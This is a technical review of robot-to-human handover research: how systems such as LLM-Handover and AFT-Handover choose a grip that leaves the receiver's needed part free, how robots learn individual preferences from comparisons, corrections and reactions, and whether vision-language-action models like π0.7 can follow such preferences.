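Someone still has to decide how reliable a grip must be to pass the filter. In the screwdriver example, the handle plan has an 80 percent chance of working, the rod plan 12 percent and the tip plan none. If the filter removes only plans that cannot work, the robot can still choose the rod plan, as it does under the product rule. If the filter requires a 50 percent chance, only the handle plan is left. Above the threshold, reliability no longer affects the choice, so the robot would choose a slightly more comfortable grip that holds 51 percent of the time over one that holds 99 percent of the time.

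### Early versions of the design

A robot that chooses its grasp this way must identify which part of the object to leave free. In *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) used a database that links parts of objects to what people do with them. Their robot considers grips outside the part the receiver needs and picks the one farthest from anywhere the receiver might hold. It then brings the object close to the receiver's hand to help people who can't move their arms far.

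In one study, 259 people watched online videos of three handover methods. The first held the object 75 centimetres from the person with an arbitrary grip. The second held it at 50 centimetres with a grip that suited the person's next task. The third was the researchers' own method, which also took the next task into account. Among the 35 people with the lowest arm mobility, 81 percent preferred the third method. Among the 179 with the highest, 3 percent preferred it and 74 percent preferred the second. Since both methods consider the next task, the groups probably disagreed about how close the robot should come. The participants didn't take objects from a real robot, but the gap is so large that one handover pose is unlikely to suit both groups.

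Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, predicted where people would hold an object from a dataset of 27 objects, each gripped by 50 people. Their simulated robot discards grips for which a grasp planner's confidence is below 0.23, and scores the rest:

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × share of the person's contact points that the gripper blocks

This is a filter followed by a weighted sum, so the robot does trade some reliability for the receiver's convenience. The filter prevents the mistake that produced the tip plan by removing grips that will almost certainly fail before the sum is computed. But it can also remove too much; for example, if the confidence scores equalled the Q-values for the three picks in the screwdriver example (1.0, 0.2 and 0), a threshold of 0.23 would eliminate the rod plan along with the tip plan.

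Wang and colleagues counted a handover as successful if the receiver could see more than half of the places where people usually hold the object, and could reach more than half of them. Penalising blocked contact points raised the success rate from 63 to 68.5 percent. Turning the object towards the receiver, so that a free handle does not point back at the robot, made a bigger difference. Without that step, the rate was only 51 percent.

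*Enabling Grasp Synthesis Approaches to Task-Oriented Grasping* (Maranci, D'Avella and colleagues, 2024) draws on the end-state comfort effect, people's preference for ending a movement in a comfortable position, but applies it to the robot's comfort rather than the receiver's. The robot discards grips from which its arm couldn't reach the final position, then favours those that keep the arm well clear of obstacles. It treats the receiver as just another obstacle. Even so, the method often found a suitable grip for handing over a screwdriver or hammer, whereas the grip that an ordinary grasp planner ranked highest was rarely the best one for the task.

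Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Semantic and Geometric Information for Zero-Shot Robot-to-Human Handover*, laid a numbered grid over a photograph of the object and asked a vision-language model which squares the person would hold and which the robot should. Restricting the robot to those regions raised its success rate from 33 to 84 percent. But the test for success used the same predicted regions, so the result shows that the robot followed the model's prediction, not that the prediction was right. A small study with a real robot, in which ten people rated the system above two others, is better evidence.

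### How LLM-Handover picks a grip

The same object can need different grips for different tasks, and a user can simply name the task. Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Handover*, describe a system that takes a short request, such as "screwdriver, to screw", and a picture from a camera that also measures depth. It then works through four steps:

1. A language model describes how the person will do the task, lists the object's relevant parts and works out which part the person will hold.
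2. A vision model marks those parts in the picture, and the language model corrects the result.
3. A grasp planner proposes grips that the robot could use.
4. The language model receives the positions of the parts, the list of grips and the part the person will hold, and returns the number of one grip.

The language model identifies the right parts more often when it has to describe the task in step 1, even though later steps don't use that description.

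Step 2 is the least reliable. The vision model alone finds 67 percent of the parts, and the language model's corrections raise this to 78 percent (from 60 to 73 percent for screwdrivers). The corrections rely on the size and position of each part, which can't always reveal a mistake. If the vision model labels a screwdriver's shaft as its handle, the two labels end up swapped, and the robot grips the handle to leave the shaft free.

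In step 3, the system keeps a few grips that are as far apart as possible. If no two of them are at least a third of the object's length apart, it gets a new set from the planner. Without this spacing, the language model might have to choose among nearly identical grips.

After picking up the object, the robot turns the part the person needs towards them. The computation takes 3 to 25 seconds. This didn't bother the people who tested the system, but the researchers consider it impractical for everyday use.

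### How often the needed part stays free

The researchers compared several ways of choosing a grip on 60 household objects. They judged by eye whether each of the 240 chosen grips would interfere with how the person needed to hold the object.

| Method | Grips that left the needed part free |
|---|---|
| EdgeGrasp, the plain grasp planner | 49% |
| GraspGPT | 53% |
| Keep-away rule | 74% |
| LLM-Handover | 79% |
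| LLM-Handover with perfect inputs | 98% |

GraspGPT uses a language model to choose grips that suit a robot's task. The task can be "handover", but the choice doesn't account for what the receiver will do afterwards. The keep-away rule uses the first three steps of LLM-Handover and then picks a grip that avoids the part the person needs.

Most of the improvement comes from knowing which part of the object the person needs. Having a language model make the final choice improves on the simple rule by only five percentage points. The language model helps most when every candidate grasp is on the part the person needs. The rule then picks a grasp at random, often near the middle, while the language model picks one at the end, which leaves the person some room.

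For the 98 percent figure, the researchers labelled the parts by hand, told the system who should hold which part, and made sure at least one candidate was in the right place. The final choice is therefore nearly always right when the earlier steps are. None of these percentages measures whether the robot would have kept hold of the object.

The plain planner does badly on "screwdriver, to screw" because most of the grips it proposes are on the handle. The same tendency helps with the unusual task of hammering with a screwdriver, where the person needs the robot to hold the handle. The plain planner got this right 80 percent of the time, but only because it has no information about the task and produces the handle plan whatever the person intends to do.

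Planning with a wrong prediction of how the receiver will use an object can work worse than planning without one. When the task was to open a jar with a spoon, the plain planner left the right part of the spoon free 53 percent of the time, about as often as random choice would. LLM-Handover did so 21 percent of the time, because its language model wrongly predicted how a person would use the spoon, and the later steps then kept the wrong part free.

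### Fourteen people and seven tasks

In a study, 14 people took objects from a real robot arm that ran LLM-Handover in some trials and GraspGPT in others, and then used each object for its task. They didn't know which method was running. The table shows how often they had to regrasp the object and which method they preferred.

| Object and task | Regrasps, GraspGPT | Regrasps, LLM-Handover | Preferred GraspGPT | Preferred LLM-Handover |
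|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver, to screw | 36% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Screwdriver, to hammer | 29% | 21% | 29% | 71% |
| Spoon, to stir | 71% | 21% | 24% | 76% |
| Pan, to cook | 36% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| Bottle, to pour | 36% | 29% | 33% | 67% |
| Hammer, to hammer | 14% | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mug, to drink | 7% | 14% | 43% | 57% |

The ordinary use of a screwdriver produced the strongest preference. Five of the 14 people had to regrasp it when GraspGPT chose the grip, and nobody did with LLM-Handover. Overall, 12 of the 14 preferred LLM-Handover.

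The comparison may be slightly unfair to GraspGPT, which predicts only where the robot should grip. To decide which way to turn the object, the researchers had to query it a second time for a grip that suited the person's task. Some of its poor handovers may have come from this improvised step.

LLM-Handover made a different mistake with the mug. It left the handle free and pointed it at the person, but held the mug upside down. Compared with GraspGPT, more people regrasped the mug (two rather than one), and slightly fewer felt that the robot had understood the task. Cakmak and colleagues' planner made the same mistake in 2011, and neither system had a rule for keeping a mug upright.

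### Borrowing from familiar objects

Part labels caused many of LLM-Handover's errors, so the same laboratory at ETH Zurich built a system that needs only the rough location of each part. *Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers on Legged Manipulators* (Tulbure, Scheidemann and colleagues, 2026) presents this system, AFT-Handover. In tests, its database held just four objects (a mug, a hammer, a pan and a bottle), each with a map of where people had touched it during use.

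Given a screwdriver, a language model can choose the hammer as the closest match and pair the screwdriver's handle with the hammer's handle and its tip with the hammer's head. The system then lines up the two shapes, and a neural network copies the hammer's touch map onto the screwdriver. In a test, the network classified 87 percent of the points on a screwdriver correctly when it copied from a hammer, and 90 percent when it copied from another screwdriver. It did much worse when the objects had little in common, with 65 percent correct when it copied from a mug to a knife, compared with 86 percent from another knife.

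AFT-Handover chooses among candidate grips with a weighted sum. It gives equal weight to how much of the person's area the grip covers and how hard the grip is for the robot to reach, and very little weight to the distance between the grip and that area. The robot may therefore cover some of the handle to avoid an awkward reach, so this isn't a pure filter either. The sum doesn't include the chance of dropping the tool, so AFT-Handover doesn't trade that chance against leaving the handle free.

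On the same 60 objects, AFT-Handover left the needed part free 83 percent of the time with the same language model as LLM-Handover, and 86 percent with a newer one. Another 14 people compared the two systems. They had to regrasp 8 percent of objects with AFT-Handover and 19 percent with LLM-Handover. Ten of the 14 preferred AFT-Handover overall, but that majority could be due to chance (p = .088).

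The screwdriver was an exception when people used it to drive a screw. LLM-Handover did slightly better than AFT-Handover on every measure, with no regrasps versus one and 52 percent of preferences versus 48. Differences this small mean little, but they do suggest that not much is left to improve once the handle is free and points the right way.

### Matching the object to the hand

AFT-Handover's touch maps average over many people, so they don't show that the same person might grip a hammer at the end for force or closer to the head for precision. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, addressed this with GENESIS-Handover:

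1. A language model writes short descriptions of different ways to hold the object for the task.
2. An image generator produces a picture of a hand holding the object in each of those ways.
3. The system estimates the three-dimensional shape of the hand in each picture and calculates how the object sits in it.
4. When the person reaches out, the robot's camera observes their hand, and the system selects the picture with the most similar finger positions.
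5. The robot moves the object to where it would sit in the person's hand if they held it as in the picture, and adjusts if the hand moves.

The robot's own grip still comes from AFT-Handover. GENESIS-Handover changes only how the robot presents the object after picking it up.

Twelve people each took five objects from both systems, which ran on a four-legged robot with an arm. The researchers then watched the videos, without knowing which system was in use, and classified how much each person had to adjust before starting the task.

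| Adjustment before use | AFT-Handover | GENESIS-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| None (a perfect handover) | 6 | 16 |
| Small | 28 | 30 |
| Big | 21 | 11 |
| Failed handover | 5 | 3 |

Perfect handovers rose from 6 to 16 out of 60, and big adjustments fell by almost half. Ten of the 12 participants thought that GENESIS-Handover presented objects in a way that suited the task better, but only eight preferred it overall. If all 12 had chosen at random, eight or more would have picked it about one time in five.

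Participants also rated how easily they could use each object straight away. The rating rose significantly for the paintbrush and perhaps for the hammer, but did not change meaningfully for the mug, the ladle or the screwdriver.

### Why people can adjust less without preferring the robot more

Scheidemann and colleagues suggest that people readily adapt to a robot in a short trial without noticing, and that the robot's novelty may also affect their answers. Someone who takes tools from a robot all day might eventually mind the extra adjustments, but the study can't test this because each participant took only five objects from each system.

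The small number of handovers may explain part of the gap. Ten extra perfect handovers among 12 people averages less than one per person. Someone who noticed one smoother handover out of five, with the other four about the same, has only a weak reason to prefer either system.

People also judge a handover by more than the position of the object. About three-quarters of participants said that the robot was slow to react, and as many were unsure when it would let go. These problems may matter more to people than a small turn of the wrist, but they give little reason to favour either system, because both used the same software to grip objects and plan movements.

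Zhang and colleagues' results depended a lot on what they asked people to rate. Thirty people took everyday objects from four versions of the robot and rated each version on seven-point scales. When the robot ignored the position of the receiver's hand, safety ratings fell from 6.1 to 4.7, but comfort ratings hardly changed (5.6 and 5.4). The researchers think people moved their own hands to compensate, which kept the handover comfortable but didn't make the gripper seem less dangerous.

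Another version chose grips only by whether the robot could hold the object. Ratings of comfort fell to 4.8, safety to 3.9 and the robot's competence from 5.8 to 4.6. Participants' belief that the robot meant well did not change significantly. They seem to have treated a bad grip as a sign of incompetence, not indifference. Asking only which robot someone prefers combines these judgements into one answer.

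With the screwdriver, LLM-Handover eliminated regrasps but GENESIS-Handover made no meaningful difference to rated usability, probably because the two systems were compared with different baselines. LLM-Handover had a serious problem to fix because its baseline, GraspGPT, often gripped the handle. GENESIS-Handover was compared with AFT-Handover, which was already designed to leave the handle free and turn it towards the person. Matching the handle more precisely to the hand gains little, because a screwdriver's handle works at any rotation, unlike that of a paintbrush or hammer, whose head must face a particular way.

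This divergence makes user satisfaction harder to measure. Researchers who count only adjustments miss the unease people feel when a gripper comes too close, while those who only ask people what they prefer may miss effort that people don't notice but that would add up over a working day.

### When no grip on the list suits the receiver

All of these systems choose from a list of candidate grips, so the result can be no better than the best candidate. With a knife, Wang and colleagues found that every stable grip overlapped the handle, so the robot blocked much of it however it ranked the candidates. Maranci and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and report that the planners they used concentrated grips on certain regions of an object. Even when Tulbure and colleagues gave AFT-Handover correct touch maps, 5 percent of its grips got in the receiver's way, partly because the planner proposed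 too few alternatives.

A longer list helps if the planner sometimes proposes suitable grips. Suppose that 5 percent of its grips on a screwdriver are on the shaft, and that the proposals are independent. A list of ten will contain no shaft grip about 60 percent of the time, but a list of 100 will contain none less than 1 percent of the time. If the planner never proposes a shaft grip, because its training favoured firm holds on handles, a longer list won't help.

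In LLM-Handover's hardware test, a lack of suitable grips caused failures in only 2 percent of 75 handovers, fewer than faulty part labels, mistaken task reasoning or problems with planning the arm's movement did. But each object lay alone on a clear table, and in a crowded drawer the robot might be able to reach only the handle.

A list can also include grips that look workable but aren't. Zhang and colleagues' filter checks the width of the object and the position of the grip, but not whether the arm can carry out the whole movement. In 132 attempts where their robot had correctly identified the object and the part to leave free, it failed to deliver the object 22 times, mainly because the arm had no feasible movement for the chosen grip. They report success rates only for the full system, so it isn't clear whether the less considerate versions failed less often.

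Test conditions can hide this weakness. Zhang and colleagues raised or propped up some objects, including knives, so that the robot could grasp them smoothly. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark that includes versions of ContactHandover and Intent-Handover, starts with the object already in the gripper. This lets the benchmark measure the quality of the handover separately from the pick, but it also allows grips that would be impossible if the object were lying on a table.

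Text2Interaction avoids one part of the problem because its search keeps sampling new grips, so the preference function can guide the search from the handle towards the shaft. It can also have the robot put the tool down and pick it up differently. Maranci and colleagues rule this out because it takes longer and is harder to control.

When the robot can reach only the handle, a filter that requires a free handle rules out every grasp, so the robot can't hand over the tool without a new grip or an extra step. A system that ranks the grasps instead will hand over the tool with the handle covered, perhaps gripping the handle at one end to leave the person some room.

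## Learning one person's preferences from feedback

What a receiver wants from a handover depends on more than their next task. Users can state some of their preferences in an instruction, but others are hard to put into words, and people may not know they have them until they have taken a few objects from the robot. The robot can still learn those preferences from how people respond, such as which of two handovers they choose or how they correct a movement.

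### Comparing two movements

The standard model assumes that a person has a hidden score for each way of doing a task, and usually picks the option with the higher score. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two handovers, the chance that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. This is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two handovers have the same score, the person picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they pick it 73 percent of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95 percent.

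The robot infers the user's scores from their choices. Suppose it starts out considering it equally likely that the user scores slow handovers one point above fast ones or one point below. The user then picks a slow one. The chance of that was 73 percent under the first possibility and 27 percent under the second, so the robot now gives the first a probability of 73 percent. Another slow choice raises this to 88 percent, and a fast choice after that lowers it back to 73 percent.

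A robot can't learn a separate score for every movement it could make. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) follows a common approach and describes each movement with a set of numbers, called features, such as the height of the handover or the speed of the approach. The person's score for a movement is a weighted sum of its features, so the robot only has to learn the weights and can then score movements the person has never seen. The score reflects only what the person likes, not the chance that the movement will work.

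The robot also has to decide which movements to show the user. It learns most from options that it scores equally, because it can't predict which one the user will prefer. But as its estimate improves, those options tend to be mediocre by the user's true preferences, so the user sees no progress even though the robot is learning. If the robot instead samples movements close to its best guess, they get better over time but look so alike that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches by sampling near the best guess, sorting the samples into groups and showing one from the centre of each group.

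They tested this with 100 simulated users, who each ranked sets of four movements 30 times. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With four features, the average over the session was 0.93 for the most informative questions and 0.88 for the combined method. With 32 features, the averages were 0.37 and 0.52. The combined method was more accurate with many features, but every method became less accurate as the number of features rose. Real users who taught one robot to hand over objects and another to gesture preferred the combined method.

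People also give inconsistent answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants compared the same robot movements in different display formats, and their choices agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

### Learning from slight corrections

With comparisons, the person can only choose among movements the robot proposes, whereas a correction lets them show it something better. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argues that a push from a person is information about how the robot should be doing its task. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and carried on as before.

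The correction doesn't have to be good, only better than what the robot proposed. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, built a system on this principle, which they call coactive learning. The robot proposes a path for carrying an object, and the user improves it in one of two ways. They can look through the robot's next-best paths on a screen and click on one they like more, or they can move a single point on the path, by hand on the real arm or with a mouse in a simulator. The robot then updates its weights:

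new weights = old weights + features of the improved path − features of the proposed path

Suppose the robot proposes to carry a knife 10 centimetres from a person, and the user shifts the path to 50 centimetres away at the same height. If distances are measured in metres, the weight on distance from people rises by 0.4 and the weight on height stays the same. The robot will then favour paths that keep farther from people.

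The researchers proved a limit on how far the robot's paths fall short of the user's ideal, averaged over all tasks so far. If each correction closes a fraction α of the gap between the proposed path and the best one, the average shortfall after T corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α√T). Someone whose corrections are half as good may therefore need four times as many to get the same guarantee. The proof allows for occasional bad corrections, which add to the shortfall.

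People needed to make few corrections. Five people trained a robot on ten supermarket checkout tasks, and two trained another on household tasks. For each task, they re-ranked paths about three times and moved about two points before they were satisfied with the robot's top path. Training took an average of 5.5 minutes per supermarket task, which is reasonable for a task the robot will repeat but long for a single handover.

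The participants also rated the paths that others had trained, and two of the five in the supermarket setting rated those paths higher on average than their own. Jain and colleagues conclude that preferences varied only slightly between people. A robot may therefore not need to learn much about the individual for tasks like keeping eggs upright.

### Three handover studies

Specifying how an object should feel as it changes hands is harder than specifying a path. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) had a robot arm give a 1.5-litre water bottle to people who walked up to it at different speeds. After each handover, the person either rated it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another one. The researchers combined both kinds of answer in one statistical model, using a comparison formula much like the one above.

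The robot adjusted seven settings, including the arm's stiffness and how much of the bottle's weight the person had to support before the fingers began to open. It made 40 handovers before its first update and ten more before each later one. Over five repetitions of the whole process, the estimated rating rose from 6.8 to about 8. The arm became less stiff in most directions, and the fingers began to open only when the person was supporting about 80 percent of the bottle's weight, up from half.

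Kupcsik and colleagues tested only one object and a small number of people. The ratings they collected also mix success with preference, because people gave lower ratings both when the robot held on to the bottle for a second or two, which the researchers counted as a failure, and when it jerked uncomfortably.

A robot can learn a person's preferences without asking for ratings. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, had the robot learn from how people took the object. They assume that each person has a comfortable arm posture and is less likely to choose a grip the farther it takes the arm from that posture. The formula is the same as for comparisons, with discomfort as a negative score and every grip the person could have used as an option. If the robot's fingers cover the screwdriver's handle, the handle isn't an option, so the robot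 shouldn't conclude that a person who takes the shaft likes the shaft.

Five participants took bicycle handlebars or a bicycle lock from the robot. In the first five handovers, the robot picked whichever object and pose would teach it most about the person's preferences. It offered only the handlebars, because their two grips are far apart and which one a person takes is informative. In the next five, it picked whichever object and pose it expected to be most comfortable for the person, and offered only the lock. The informative handovers led to better predictions of how people would take objects in 16 test handovers, but only for the first one or two rounds of training. Four of the five people preferred the comfortable handovers, though they rated both kinds as equally easy physically. Everyone did the comfortable handovers second, so practice may have contributed to this preference.

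Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, went further and used people's bodily reactions. Twelve people who had never worked with a robot arm each took a mug from one 50 times and put it under a coffee machine. The robot could vary the mug's orientation (three options), its distance from the person (two) and the duration of the movement (two), which makes 12 combinations. It tried each one once, then increasingly repeated those with the highest reward. The reward was the average of three scores:

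- how promptly the person began to move and how steadily they faced the mug
- how far their wrist and elbow stayed from the limits of their range
- how little energy the robot used.

Afterwards, participants said which options they preferred. The robot had settled on the preferred orientation for seven of the 12 participants, the preferred distance for nine, and the preferred speed for nine. Random choices would match about four people on orientation, six on distance, and six on speed, so the robot learned something, but not reliably. On average, at least two of the three settings matched the participant's preferences after about 21 handovers, or seven minutes.

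Two participants reacted in ways the researchers hadn't expected. One made herself concentrate and moved the same way every time, even when the settings were far from what she wanted. Another was more easily distracted when he found the robot's movements predictable, and the system counted his distraction as discomfort. Stated preferences may not be fully reliable either. One person complained that the robot hadn't made the mug easy to grasp, although the robot had settled on the options he said he preferred.

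### One correction, applied to a new layout

In *Pack It My Way* (September 2026), Kotapati, Gao and Lin tested whether a single correction is enough. Twelve people watched a robot place an object in a container that already held two others, then corrected the placement in two ways. In one, the participant directed a remote human expert who steered the arm. In the other, the participant spoke one instruction to a voice agent, which matched keywords to a fixed set of commands. Either way, the robot stored the correction as a direction and distance from the other objects. The researchers then rearranged those objects, and the robot applied the stored correction to the new layout.

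The three tasks were protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects. Right after the correction, the expert and the voice agent produced equally good placements for packing and grouping, but the study couldn't establish this for protection. In the new layout, protection quality didn't change significantly. Grouping got worse with the voice agent but not with the expert. An instruction such as "group it with Object 2" expresses a relationship between the objects, but the robot had stored only a distance and a direction.

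Packing scores rose in the new layout, although the robot had received no further feedback. These scores are a poor guide to whether the robot respected each person's preference. The researchers scored packing by the area of the triangle between the three objects' centres, with smaller triangles scoring higher. Three widely spaced objects in a straight line would therefore get a perfect score, and a loose arrangement could score low even when the person had asked for it.

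Eight of the 12 participants found it equally easy to express what they wanted with either method. Five considered the human expert more reliable, three the voice agent, and four saw no difference.

### A model in place of the person

A robot could avoid asking for feedback by having a model judge its behaviour. In *The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, March 2026), a vision-language model evaluates images of a robot's planned gesture in a simulator. If it judges the gesture unnatural or unsuitable, it identifies the step at fault and suggests a change. The system tries three values for the relevant joint, and the model scores each from 1 to 10. The search continues until one scores at least 8.

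Fifty people watched videos of five robots in 20 social situations, such as returning a wave, and rated the gestures on a seven-point scale for clarity, suitability and likeability. Revised gestures averaged 4.5, compared with 3.79 for the same system without revision and 3.4 for an adapted version of an earlier system. Revision took 10 to 20 minutes per gesture, so it has to be done in advance.

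The model did worse where people want different things. When a person stood sadly in front of a small duck-shaped robot, the revised response scored 3.9, compared with 4.4 for the earlier system's response. Lim and colleagues suggest that some people want comfort then and others want a joke. A model with no information about the user can at best supply widely shared preferences, which might help when a mug is held upside down but not when the user is left-handed.

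### What each kind of feedback can teach

The amount of feedback varied widely between studies. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), 19 of 25 people were happy with the handshake a robot had learned from their choices.

| Study | What the person provides | What the robot learns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotapati and colleagues | A spoken or guided correction | Where to place one object | 1 correction |
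| Jain and colleagues | A slightly better path | Weights for a path's features | About 5 corrections per task |
| Bestick and colleagues | Their choice of grip | A comfortable arm posture | 5 handovers |
| *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences* | Choices between handshakes | Amplitude, frequency and stiffness | 10 trials |
| Lagomarsino and colleagues | Bodily reactions | The best of 12 combinations | About 21 handovers |
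| Kupcsik and colleagues | Ratings and comparisons | Seven controller settings | 40 handovers before the first update |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the robots had different things to learn and the researchers used different criteria for when to stop. But a correction gives the robot more information than a choice between two options, since it shows which way to change and by how much. Bodily reactions take no extra effort from the person, but the robot needs many of them.

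An instruction, as in Text2Interaction, can convey a complicated wish in one sentence, whereas comparisons and corrections can teach only what the robot's features describe. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) used a short practice task to predict the order in which 19 people would assemble a model aeroplane. One person left a propeller part until last, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers. The robot could not have learned this preference because its features covered effort and changes of part or tool, but not fragility, though a user could have explained it in a few words. Feedback works better for preferences that are hard to specify precisely in words, such as the stiffness of an arm or the pressure of a wipe.

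Nemlekar and colleagues also show that learning an individual's preferences may add little to prediction accuracy. Their method predicted 87 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 54 percent for random guesses. But with random weights on the same features, it still predicted 83 percent correctly. Most of the improvement came from choosing sensible features, and only four percentage points came from learning each person's weights.

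How well a preference transfers to new objects depends on how the robot stores it. Jain and colleagues described objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp or electronic, so a correction about carrying water past a laptop could also apply to other liquids and electronic devices. Robots with earlier training ranked paths better from the start on new tasks, though transfer was harder when both the object and the surroundings changed. Ardón and colleagues report 90.8 percent accuracy on new objects for a model that chooses a handover based on the receiver's arm mobility and next task. The model learned from everyone in their online study, so it transfers the preferences of people with similar mobility rather than those taught by one person.

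Preferences also change as people get used to a robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over repeated sessions. One participant at first refused to let the robot deal with other people because they saw independence as part of their identity, but later found the robot better at asking people to move. Another wanted the robot to take the lead throughout.

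The standard way of learning from comparisons assumes that preferences stay the same. In the earlier example, a user who picks the slow handover ten times and then comes to prefer fast ones has to pick the fast one ten times before the robot rates the two preferences as equally likely again. Giving old answers less weight would let the robot adapt sooner, but it would need more feedback to reach the same confidence. A new instruction takes effect immediately, as long as the user notices that their preference has changed and says so.

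### Combining a learned score with success

Once a robot has learned to score how much someone will like an option, the usual next step is to add that score to the task reward. The designer must then again choose how much weight to give the score, which is harder when it was learned from comparisons. Adding 100 points to every score doesn't change which option the person is predicted to prefer, so the scores have no natural zero. Their scale also depends on how consistently the person answers.

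The reward in the mug study gave equal weight to the person's attention, their posture and the robot's energy use. When one participant's reactions stayed the same whatever the robot did, only the energy score still varied, so the robot learned to minimize its own energy use. Lagomarsino and colleagues suggest giving each person their own weights, but this doesn't help when no set of weights would lead the robot to the right plan.

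Some systems avoid adding the scores. Jain and colleagues first generate paths that the arm can follow without collisions, then rank them by the learned score. This needs no weight, but it has the same limits as filtering grips because it treats all paths that pass as equally reliable. Kupcsik and colleagues let people rate the whole handover, including any failure, so each person decides how much a failure counts. But someone who has taken a bottle five times without a problem can't tell whether the robot would drop it once in 20 attempts or once in 1,000, so their ratings won't reflect the difference.

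The product rule is another solution, if the robot can turn the learned score R into a probability. Let R₀ be the score of a handover that the user would accept half the time. The preference function is then F = 1 / (1 + exp(R₀ − R)). Suppose a grip on the screwdriver's shaft scores two points above R₀ and works 60 percent of the time, while a grip on the handle scores one point below R₀ and works 95 percent of the time. Their F-values are 0.88 and 0.27. Multiplying each by the grip's probability of success gives 0.53 and 0.26, so the robot grips the shaft.

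Comparisons alone can't determine R₀, because they show which of two handovers the user prefers but not whether either is good enough. The robot would also have to ask whether the user was content with a particular handover. It might have to ask again later, since a user who tolerates an awkward handover in the first week may not tolerate it in the tenth.

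## Whether end-to-end robot models follow preferences

A planner can multiply success by preference only if it has a number for each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) normally has neither, because it maps images and an instruction directly to movements, with no intermediate step where a designer could insert Q or F. The user's preferences can therefore affect the robot's actions only through the prompt or the training examples.

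### How a VLA chooses a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It builds on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on images and text. A smaller added network, the action expert, produces 50 movement commands at a time. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of motion, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before the model produces new ones.

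End-to-end robot models learn mainly by imitation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a demonstrator's recorded movements more probable, given the images and prompt from that demonstration. This objective doesn't include the chance that a movement will work or that anyone will like it. The model's movements tend to work because most demonstrators succeeded, and they suit a user only as far as the demonstrators happened to do the task the way that user likes.

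If nearly every demonstration shows a robot gripping screwdrivers by the handle, asking it to grip the shaft may have no effect. Ai and colleagues explain that when a robot always does the same thing in a scene, a model trained on that data often repeats that action regardless of the instruction. They tested this by asking for the opposite of what the data showed, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled, and π0.7 did much better. But to reverse another task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it also needed computer-generated pictures of what the scene should look like next.

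### Training on success

A model that only imitates can do no better than its demonstrators, so developers also let models practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe one such method:

1. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an expert stepping in to correct it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
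3. The value function estimates whether each recorded action improved the robot's prospects, and the developers add "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the prompt accordingly.
4. When the robot is working, the prompt says "positive", which makes the better kind of action more likely.

The method more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded garments per hour on the harder tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

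The value function resembles Q but also counts time, so the training favours the fastest way to succeed. That suits a factory that assembles boxes, but it would be wrong for someone who wants a robot to approach slowly with a screwdriver.

Amin and colleagues also show that a robot can learn a preference when it is built into the definition of success. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. This is the same idea as relabelling grasps by their purpose, and it is just as impractical for individual tastes, since 1,200 attempts are too many to teach a robot one customer's preference.

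Papers on "preference" training for VLAs are often about success too. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that trains a VLA on moments when a person had to take over from the robot. It also describes an earlier method, GRAPE, that uses successful and failed attempts. In these methods, the "preferred" attempt is the one that worked. This training may help a robot drop fewer screwdrivers, but it doesn't teach it which end a particular person wants to be handed.

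### Describing the manner as well as the task

Developers can instead label training data by how the robot did the task. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues recorded how long each attempt took, and had people mark mistakes and rate quality from 1 to 5. A prompt can then specify that the robot should peel vegetables in about 8,000 time steps, at quality 5 and without mistakes. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. When the researchers added lower-quality demonstrations of laundry folding, the model trained with labels kept improving, while the one trained without them could get worse.

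A user who wants a slower robot could ask for more time steps. But the researchers always requested the highest quality, no mistakes and a duration at the fast end of the recorded range. Their results show that the labels improve performance, but are weaker evidence on whether the model can serve people with different tastes. A single quality score also reflects what the annotator thinks is good.

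The generated pictures may express some preferences better than words. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the robot should grasp the handle, whereas a picture can show the grip. A picture of the gripper closed around a screwdriver's shaft would describe the rod plan quite precisely.

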